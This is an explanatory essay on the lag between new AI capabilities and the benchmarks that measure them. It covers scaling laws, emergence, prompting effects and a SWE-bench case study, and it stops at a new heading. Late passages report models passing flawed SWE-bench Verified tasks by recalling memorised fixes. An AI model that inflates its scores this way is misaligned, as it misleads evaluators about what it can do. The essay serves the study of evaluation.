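# The lag between new AI abilities and the benchmarks that measure them

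## What the lag is and why it matters

Measurement lag is the time between when AI models first show an ability and when a test of that ability first exists. The idea applies mainly to general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and people then use them in ways the developers may never have planned. Nobody knows in advance everything such a model will be able to do. People find out by using and testing it, and somebody has to think of, write and check each test. An ability may therefore exist for months or years before anyone can measure it. A test can also be published long before any model can pass it.

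### Benchmarks and other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A simple benchmark might test addition. A typical task would be "What is 437 plus 285?", and the model would get one point for answering exactly 722 and zero points otherwise. Its overall score would be the percentage of sums it gets right. Because the sums and the rule stay the same, researchers can compare the scores of a model from 2020 and a model from 2026. Most benchmarks in current use have harder tasks, such as repairing real software, and some need elaborate scoring.

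An evaluation is any systematic test of a model, and benchmarks are only one kind. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and search a model for weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. This flexibility is the method's main advantage over benchmarks, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare. It also makes the results hard to reproduce, because they vary with who is on the team and which tools the model has. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. One-off studies like these can establish that a model has an ability before any benchmark for it exists, so the date of the "first test" depends on which kinds of test are counted.

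### What the training curve leaves out

Developers have one measurement that doesn't require a list of abilities. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how bad those predictions are on average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how the loss falls along a power law when developers scale up the model, its training data and its computing power together in the right proportions. For computing power $C$, the law has the form $L = aC^{-b}$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log L = \log a - b \log C$, and the measured points stay close to it over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore train some small models, fit the line to their losses, and predict roughly what loss a far larger and more expensive model will reach.

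Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models get larger. Ganguli and colleagues report how well GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in several sizes, did three-digit addition. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. The same pattern appears on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

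A model's average loss can improve smoothly while a particular ability jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. If sums made up a hundred-thousandth of the training text, a model could go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, and the average loss would hardly move. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average. Researchers still dispute how sudden the jumps are, but that matters less for measurement lag than the fact that someone has to write a test before anyone can track an ability. Nobody could plot progress on addition until someone had written addition problems, and nobody can tell from the loss that a test is missing.

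### Abilities that nobody has asked for

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a developer can train and release a large language model while unaware of most of what it can do. The model accepts any text on any subject, but an ability can be seen only when an input requires it, and no one can try every input. They add that larger models tend to be harder to characterise.

One example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything, so a product that seemed to have a single purpose gave them general access to GPT-3.

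Their other example is an experiment in predicting whether defendants will commit another crime. COMPAS is an algorithm that scores this risk, and a public dataset pairs its scores with what more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, went on to do. Other researchers had earlier asked people to make the same prediction from a short description of each defendant. Ganguli and colleagues gave those descriptions, along with a few solved examples, to language models of increasing size. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS. It also reproduced the racial bias in COMPAS. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted re-offending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The experimenters do not think anyone should use language models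 for this. They chose the task because its harms are obvious, and their point was that nobody had intended the models to have this ability.

The experiment only partly supports the argument. A score of 63% is modest, and since the models saw solved examples first, some of the "hidden" ability may be skill at picking up a pattern from those examples. But the experiment is good evidence about timing. The dataset, the descriptions and the human comparison all existed before the researchers ran any model on them, so they had almost nothing to build. The ability had gone unmeasured because no one had asked the question. In another of their experiments, which used language models as simple recommendation systems, the models also improved with size at a task for which researchers did not usually study them.

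Ganguli and colleagues show that abilities can go unnoticed, but they don't establish how often this happens or how long it lasts.

### Defining the lag

Putting a length on it takes two dates:

measurement lag = test date − appearance date

The lag for an ability category is the time from its appearance date, when a model first showed the ability, to its test date, when a test of it first existed. An ability category is a kind of task that people come to treat as one thing a model can or cannot do, such as fixing bugs in real code or changing people's opinions. Each date is set by a stated rule, because a different rule can give a different date. If models could first add three-digit numbers in June 2020 and the first addition test came out in June 2021, the lag would be twelve months. It would be minus twelve months if the test had come out in June 2019.

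People confuse this lag with several other quantities. One is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high on a benchmark that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. The addition test would be saturated once every new model got 99 sums in 100 right. In the system card for GPT-5.4 (the document in which a company reports its tests of a model), OpenAI explains that it had introduced a harder set of conversations because its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI was already measuring how its models handled disallowed content, but it needed a harder test. The replacement lag is the time between the saturation of an old benchmark and the arrival of one that can measure stronger models.

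Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which existing tests do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real use. Many benchmarks are out of date or narrow, and some models' training data contained the questions. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human repair before a real project could use it, so the test overstated the agent's ability. In another, researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. In both cases a test existed but was a poor guide. Bengio and colleagues mention in passing that "timely" evidence is hard to produce, which comes close to measurement lag. But most of the gap they describe would remain even if every test had been ready before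 the model was.

Measurement lag is easily confused with the "evals gap", a term from *The Evals Gap* (2024), a post by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The evals gap is the shortfall, in both number and quality, between the safety tests that people have and those needed to make rigorous claims about a model. After talking to developers, outside testers and government institutes, Apollo Research reported a shared belief that existing tests only spot-check the risks they address, and it warned that the shortfall may grow. Unlike the evals gap, a measurement lag is a length of time, and it ends when someone publishes the first test of an ability. That test hardly narrows the evals gap, because it covers only a few of the ways in which the ability could do harm.

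*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, uses $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ for the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ for those that evaluation has adequately characterised. During the lag, a relevant ability still lacks a test, so it is in the first set but not the second. The same is true of an ability with bad tests, so the size of the difference between the sets is a poor measure of the lag.

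### What depends on the tests

Late tests matter because companies and governments act on the results. Bengio and colleagues note that highly consequential decisions about releasing models rest partly on evaluations, and that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer agrees to add specified safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified level of a dangerous ability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with required protections. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

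OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a scheme treats an ability without a test. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. One is that the risk is "measurable", meaning that the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. In the April 2025 version, three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When it announced the update, OpenAI described these as established areas with mature evaluations. Each has written "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and crossing one obliges the company to have particular safeguards or security controls in place.

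Abilities that don't meet the criteria go on a list of research categories, which OpenAI works on understanding and measuring. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, was on that list. Under the framework, it could lead to a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only if the model had already reached High or Critical in one of the tracked areas. A leap in autonomy alone would not have triggered any safeguard. Some abilities are on the list for reasons other than missing tests, such as being harmful only in combination with others, but an ability nobody can yet measure likewise triggers no safeguard on its own.

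Cybersecurity shows what happens when tests already exist. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, which required stronger safeguards. The process took 25 days. It also put a burden on the company. Between the two announcements, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. The experts' role suggests that judgement can make up for incomplete tests, but they had a written threshold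 to judge against, and there is no such threshold for an ability that nobody has named.

A test may also fail to give a clear answer. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but evaluation methods were not good enough to determine whether they had crossed it.

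The law now partly depends on benchmarks too. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators must establish with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Apollo Research complained in 2024 that nobody had yet specified the capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests the law called for. GovAI traces parts of the Act, and of state laws in California and New York, back to the companies' own frameworks. The laws also influence the companies in turn. When OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. An ability that the company's tests miss is therefore likely to be missing from its legal paperwork too.

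Some rules avoid this problem by using the computing power used in training as their trigger, which a regulator can check without knowing what the model can do. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training compute does not account for.

Much therefore depends on whether tests arrive in time. Finding out whether they usually do requires dates, and arguments about hidden abilities include very few. The questions are how long the lag is when both an ability's appearance and its first benchmark can be dated, why it lasts that long, and whether it is getting shorter.

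## How to date an ability and its first test

Two people looking at the same history can disagree by years about how late a test was, usually because they dated different events. It helps to write down the dating rules before looking up any dates, then calculate the lag under several of them.

### The procedure

The first step is to state the ability in one sentence that a test could check. For example, "Given an English description of a short program, the model writes a program that does what the description asks" can be tested by collecting descriptions, running the resulting programs and counting how many work. "Can program" is too loose, since it covers everything from a one-line formula to an operating system. The same definition has to be used for both dates. If the appearance date comes from models designing web pages and the test date from a benchmark of Python functions, the difference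 between the dates isn't the lag for either ability.

There are three ways to date an ability's appearance. The simplest is to use the first public demonstration, which is easy to find, but the demonstrator may have discarded many bad outputs to get a good one. Another is to use the first released model that does the task reliably. This is closer to what users care about, but someone has to decide what success rate counts as reliable. The most exacting is to set a pass mark on a test, then run the test on old models to find the first that reaches it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later used this method, called retrospective measurement, for long tasks. It treats all models alike, but it works only for models that people can still run.

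The test date needs a rule as well, and the right one depends on what the lag is for:

- The first published test items mark when researchers could have measured the ability at all.
- The first dedicated public benchmark marks when they could compare models on it.
- The first benchmark with a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same tasks) marks when they could compare models with people.
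- The first routine use in model release reports marks when companies were regularly checking for the ability.

The last step is to subtract the date each ability appeared from the date of its first test and report the full range of lags, including negative ones, where the test came first. If four abilities have lags of 12, 12, −12 and −12 months, the average is zero. Counting the negative lags as zero would raise the average to six months.

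### A worked example: writing code from a description

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving selected outsiders access in July. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, soon used it to produce web-page layouts from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*). In another prompt, quoted by Business Insider, he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons. The blog post *Fun with GPT-3*, dated 18 July 2020, already describes his tool, and Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of the first month, lists several similar projects by other people. OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code, and the programmer John Carmack called the discovery that it could "almost accidental".

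A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For each problem, the model is given the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. One problem is to add up all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. An answer counts only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks that average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied the training data, already held solutions to many existing ones. GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 28.8%.

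HumanEval came out twelve months after the July 2020 demonstrations. With a pass mark of 25%, however, the first model to show the ability is Codex, and the lag is zero because OpenAI described Codex and HumanEval in the same paper.

Both figures can change. The demonstrations in July weren't the first. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed a model writing code from English instructions. VentureBeat (2020) found the demonstration "incredible to see" but not very practical. WIRED later explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on code from GitHub, making it the same sort of model as Codex. Measured from Build, the lag is fourteen months.

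The Build demonstration also makes the threshold lag of zero less impressive. OpenAI had some kind of code-writing model more than a year before HumanEval came out, and outsiders couldn't find out how it would have scored. When a company publishes a model and its benchmark in one paper, the threshold lag is zero however long the company has had the model.

The APPS benchmark came out before HumanEval, in May 2021. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced 10,000 problems from coding websites, with more than 130,000 checks for the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that "anecdotal evidence" suggested GPT-3 could write code, but found that it solved only 0.20% of the introductory problems. This is better evidence about the July demonstrations than the 0% on HumanEval, because they tested the largest version of GPT-3 available,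 believed to have 175 billion parameters, while the largest plain GPT model in Chen and colleagues' chart has 12 billion.

Older datasets could push the test date back much further. CONCODE, from 2018, pairs short descriptions with Java code, and SPoC, from 2019, pairs line-by-line pseudocode with C++ programs and checks whether the programs run correctly. Whether they count depends on the sentence from the first step. SPoC tests translation more than programming, since a person has already worked out every line. CONCODE starts from real descriptions, but researchers scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs often get similar BLEU scores, so a good score on CONCODE could not have shown that the programs worked. CONCODE therefore has the first test items but tests the stated ability poorly.

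The table gives the lag for four appearance dates and three test dates. It includes GPT-Neo, an open-source model from March 2021 that scored 6.4% on HumanEval when Chen and colleagues tested it.

| Appearance date | CONCODE (2018) | APPS (May 2021) | HumanEval (July 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration at Build, May 2020 | about −2 years | 12 months | 14 months |
| GPT-3 demonstrations, July 2020 | about −2 years | 10 months | 12 months |
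| GPT-Neo passes 5% on HumanEval, March 2021 | about −3 years | 2 months | 4 months |
| Codex passes 25% on HumanEval, July 2021 | about −3 years | −2 months | 0 months |

Two of the stricter rules, on reliability and human baselines, give no date yet. Codex was hardly reliable. Its chances of solving three sample problems from Chen and colleagues in a single attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, and each extra step in a description cut its pass rate by a factor of two or three. If "reliably" means solving half the problems at the first attempt, the benchmark came before the ability and the lag is negative. The available statements about human performance are estimates rather than measured scores. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to beat Codex, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe their introductory problems as ones most programmers with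 a year or two of experience could answer.

About a year passed between people first seeing GPT-3 write code and having a good public test of that ability. It would be wrong to describe this as a year in which GPT-3 could program and nobody noticed, because people noticed within days and proper tests later showed that it could program very little. The demonstrations were also easier than the tests, since the code for something like a watermelon button didn't have to pass unit tests.

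### How scoring moves the date

WIRED's report on APPS said that the best model succeeded 14% of the time on introductory problems. That model was GPT-Neo, and the figure matches the share of individual checks that its programs passed, 14.7%. It completely solved only 3.9% of the problems. With a pass mark of 10%, GPT-Neo has the ability if we count checks passed, but not if we count problems solved.

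The number of attempts matters too. Chen and colleagues generate $n$ programs for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 2 programs out of 200 work. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, but a hundred attempts include a working program about 75% of the time. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, while GPT-Neo solved 6.4% and 21.4%. If the pass mark is 20%, allowing a hundred attempts moves the appearance date from July 2021, when Codex came out, back to March, when GPT-Neo did. The earlier date is reasonable if the user has unit tests to pick out the working program, but less so for a programmer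 who wants one good suggestion.

A very low pass mark, such as any score above zero, could date an ability from a lucky guess. Some APPS problems have only two or three test cases. GPT-Neo passed 18 such problems, but when Hendrycks and colleagues inspected its answers, they found that 9 were wrong. The model passed only about 56 problems in the whole benchmark, so roughly one pass in six was accidental.

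*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then climb. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and much the same basic design, later beat chance. If these jumps are real, which researchers have debated since 2022, each ability can be dated to the release of the first model above the jump. Wei and colleagues warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data could let a smaller model acquire it.

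Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of $L$ tokens (the pieces of text a model handles, here single digits) and gets each one right with probability $p$. If the digits are independent, the chance that the whole answer is exactly right is $p^L$, while the average number of wrong digits is $L(1-p)$. For five-digit answers the two measures behave like this:

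| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer exactly right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, but the exact scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. Suppose the rows are four models, one released each January from 2019 to 2022, and someone publishes the first addition test in July 2021. For the same models and test, the lag depends on how the ability is defined. If the ability is "gets most of the digits right", it appeared in January 2021 and the lag is six months. If it is "gets at least half the sums exactly right", it appeared in January 2022 and the lag is minus six months.

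A small test exaggerates the jump. The weakest model in the table gets about one sum in 400 right, so on a test of 100 sums it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic problems, even the smallest did better than chance. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers also turned the jumps into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit or none on multiple-choice questions.

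Wei and colleagues had already cautioned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. But in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defended the method because it is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. This seems right for dating an ability, because users rely on the whole answer. The scoring rule should reflect that, even if it makes progress look sudden.

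The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' results on two academic exams during training, using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which was the probability given to the right answer. On all three, improvement began only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition models that differed only in their random starting values. They fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers, even under a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten random starts for each of five model sizes, and traced sudden gains during training to the moment when a model learned which parts of the text to use for the task.

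The largest of those five sizes had 410 million parameters, so it isn't clear how much chance matters in models hundreds of times bigger. If it matters there too, the date an ability appeared applies only to one model, and repeating the same training run might have produced the ability a generation earlier or later.

The scoring rule should match the sentence from the first step, so a sum needs an exact answer and a program must pass all its unit tests. A second date, worked out with partial credit, is also useful. If the two dates are far apart, readers should know that the lag depends heavily on the choice of score.

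### How prompting moves the date

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning the model so that it shows what it can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a later version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. When they simply asked for the answer, the model got 17.7% right. They then added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. Accuracy rose to 78.7%.

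The wording mattered a great deal. The model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which was slightly worse than adding nothing. It scored 33.8% when shown eight solved problems with just their answers, and 93.0% when the reasoning was written out too. So someone who tried only the ordinary methods would have concluded that the model failed on about two thirds or more of these problems.

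Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 from 2020. It scored 3.3% with the plain question, 19.0% with the added sentence and 44.3% with worked reasoning. With a pass mark of 40%, none of the models they ran on MultiArith passed without step-by-step prompting, which would date the ability later than their experiments in spring 2022. The original GPT-3 passes with worked reasoning, which moves the date back to 2020. MultiArith dates from 2015, so the lag changes from minus seven years or lower to about minus five.

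The lag is negative either way, but the ability went unrecognised for about two years while a suitable test was freely available. A negative lag therefore means only that people *could* have measured the ability in time.

The ability can be dated from GPT-3 itself or from the discovery of the prompt. The later date is reasonable for users, since a user in 2020 who didn't know the trick got no benefit from the ability. The earlier date matters more to a developer deciding whether to release GPT-3, because anybody might find the prompt after release, and the developer couldn't take the model back from those who had it. When an ability is dangerous, the earlier date is safer to use.

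Elicitation can move an ability's date back only so far. Step-by-step prompting didn't help the smaller versions of GPT-3, which scored in single figures whatever the prompt. Elicitation also can't include teaching the model something new. Codex's programming ability, for example, shouldn't be dated to GPT-3 in 2020, because most of it evidently came from extra training. Codex's makers trained it on 100 billion tokens, mostly of code, and were surprised to find that starting from a trained GPT model gave no better results than starting from scratch.

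Lighter methods are easier to accept. *CodeT* (2022) had a later Codex model write its own tests and use them to choose among its answers, which raised its score on introductory APPS problems by 7.4 percentage points. The gains on the competition problems were not significant. A gain of 7.4 points could lift a model above a pass mark, so an appearance date should be reported with the prompts, tools and tuning used to get the result.

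### How the choice of cases biases the result

Even when applied carefully, these rules can give a misleading answer if the abilities are a biased sample. People remember GPT-3's coding because it surprised them. Hardly anyone talks about an ability that appeared three years after its benchmark, on a test everyone was already using. Suppose there are twenty abilities, half with a lag of twelve months and half with a lag of minus twelve. The average lag is zero, but someone who picks the five most surprising abilities will probably pick five whose tests came late and report a lag of a year.

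In the argument over emergence, the published examples tended to be the ones with striking curves. Schaeffer and colleagues checked all 39 of the preferred scoring rules in BIG-Bench and found signs of emergence in at most 5. Even if every published example had been sound, someone who read only those examples could not have known how unusual they were.

The best protection is to list the abilities before looking at any dates, using a source unrelated to how late their tests appeared. The list could come from a catalogue of benchmarks, but that would leave out every ability that still has no test. This omission also distorts trends over time, a bias called right truncation. A list of the tasks people use models for would be better, though someone would have to turn each task into a testable statement.

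Software agents, long autonomous tasks, situational awareness and persuasion are a biased sample of abilities. They attract attention largely because they are useful or alarming, and some are well known because evaluators were unprepared for them. Their lags can show that long delays happen and roughly how long they get. Judging how common such delays are also requires counting the abilities that already had tests when they appeared.

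## First case: software work done by agents

GPT-3 and Codex wrote short programs in a single pass. Agentic software work is closer to what programmers do for a living. A model reads an existing code base, edits some of the files, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, without help from a person. An agent is the model plus the program that runs this loop by passing the model's commands to a computer and returning the results. A testable statement of the ability is "Given a bug report for real software and the software's code, the agent fixes the bug without breaking anything else."

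Such loops became famous in spring 2023. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 split a goal into smaller steps and carry them out in turn. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes it as "one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously". People used it to write and debug software, among many other things, but it often got stuck repeating the same step. It became famous through demonstrations, which couldn't show how many real bugs it could fix.

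### SWE-bench

In October 2023, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for fixing real bugs, built from existing work on GitHub. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the project's maintainers accept or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

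For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines. It doesn't see the tests. Its answer counts only if it passes both the tests that the human fix made pass and other tests that check whether older features still work. The human fixes changed 33 lines on average, so finding the right lines is much of the difficulty.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. For this ability, the test existed before models could pass it, even though Jimenez and colleagues open their paper by stating that language models "have outpaced our ability to evaluate them effectively".

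But none of those models was working as an agent. A search program picked out files that resembled the issue, and the model had to write the whole fix in one attempt, without opening another file or running anything. At one of the text lengths the researchers tried, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When they gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. The benchmark suited agents well, but its first scores measured how well models could write a fix from files chosen for them.

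### Devin and SWE-agent

The following spring, the start-up Cognition tested its agent Devin on a random quarter of the tasks, with up to 45 minutes for each. Devin solved 79 of 570, or 13.86%, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). In one successful run, Devin copied a faulty suggestion from the issue, ran the tests, got errors and corrected the line. Cognition took the fact that 72% of successful runs lasted more than ten minutes as a sign that being able to retry helped.

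Devin's score alone can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of a better model. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (May 2024) kept the model fixed in *SWE-agent*. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of SWE-bench with the one-go method and 12.47% when it worked through SWE-agent, a program with simple commands for searching code, viewing a hundred lines at a time and editing them. The program also rejected edits that contained certain basic errors and prompted the model to try again. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Just over half of the gain on these tasks therefore came from letting the model act and see the results at all.

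Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. The model's ability to fix about one issue in eight had therefore existed for six months before anyone published a way to bring it out, much as step-by-step prompting later revealed arithmetic skill in GPT-3. The ability may even be older than the benchmark, if the original GPT-4 of March 2023 also had it. Yang and colleagues reported results only for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so their results don't show whether it did.

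### Repairing the benchmark

Cognition had noticed a task that no agent could fairly pass, because the hidden test required an error message in one exact wording. Such tasks turned out to be common. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, so it hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the check.

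In one of the bad tasks, a user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the hidden test, the software had to print a particular warning that the setting was obsolete. Programmers had agreed on the wording in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

The filters that cut 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 were automatic. A computer can confirm that a test fails before a fix and passes after it, but a person has to read the issue to judge whether the test is fair.

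In August 2024 OpenAI and the original researchers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, up from 16% of the original benchmark with the best openly available agent program. The new set's larger share of easy tasks explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible ones. The main test of this ability had therefore understated it for ten months, and poor agent programs could understate it further. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on the easier set of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the agent program.

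### Calculating the lag

The last date needed is when agents became competent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of progress, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on Verified in October 2024, which is close enough to half to count as competent here.

| Appearance date | SWE-bench (October 2023) | SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT comes out, March 2023 | about 6 months | about 16 months |
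| GPT-4 Turbo comes out, November 2023 (12% in later tests) | −1 month | 9 months |
| Devin solves 14%, March 2024 | −5 months | 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 49% of Verified, October 2024 | −12 months | −2 months |

SWE-bench contained the first test items for the ability as defined here and was the first benchmark dedicated to it. Routine use in release reports began with SWE-bench Verified, some time after August 2024. The rule that requires a human baseline gives no date, because OpenAI's developers estimated how long each fix would take rather than timing anyone making it.

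The original SWE-bench has a positive lag only if the ability is dated from AutoGPT. This is weak evidence, because AutoGPT showed that people could run GPT-4 in a loop but didn't show that it could fix bugs in large code bases. Under every rule that uses a measured success rate, the first benchmark came before the ability. This counts against the view that benchmarks generally lag behind abilities, although a company could have had a better private agent before October 2023.

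The result for Verified is less favourable. Agents could solve more than a tenth of the original tasks five to nine months before anyone could trust the score, but a reliable test existed by the time they could solve about half.

### The scores of 2026

Verified was useful for about a year and a half. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% in May 2025, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, according to Kaliaperumal. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which the hand-checking of 2024 had missed. Some tests required a function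 name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the issue didn't describe.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, each could reproduce details of some tasks from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the fix when given only a task's identification number.

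The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. With a score of 97%, Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks. If Vals AI used the same tasks and tests, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Good guesses may explain some of those passes, but memory more likely explains many of them. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled which release of the software had introduced the feature that the tests required.

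Scores on code that models can't have seen are much lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at problems from companies' private code. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may be harder, so we can't use the difference to measure memorisation.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these tasks reject good solutions, as in Verified, while others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. According to the audit, these problems arise because the tests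 come from pull requests, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every other solution.

### Building whole programs

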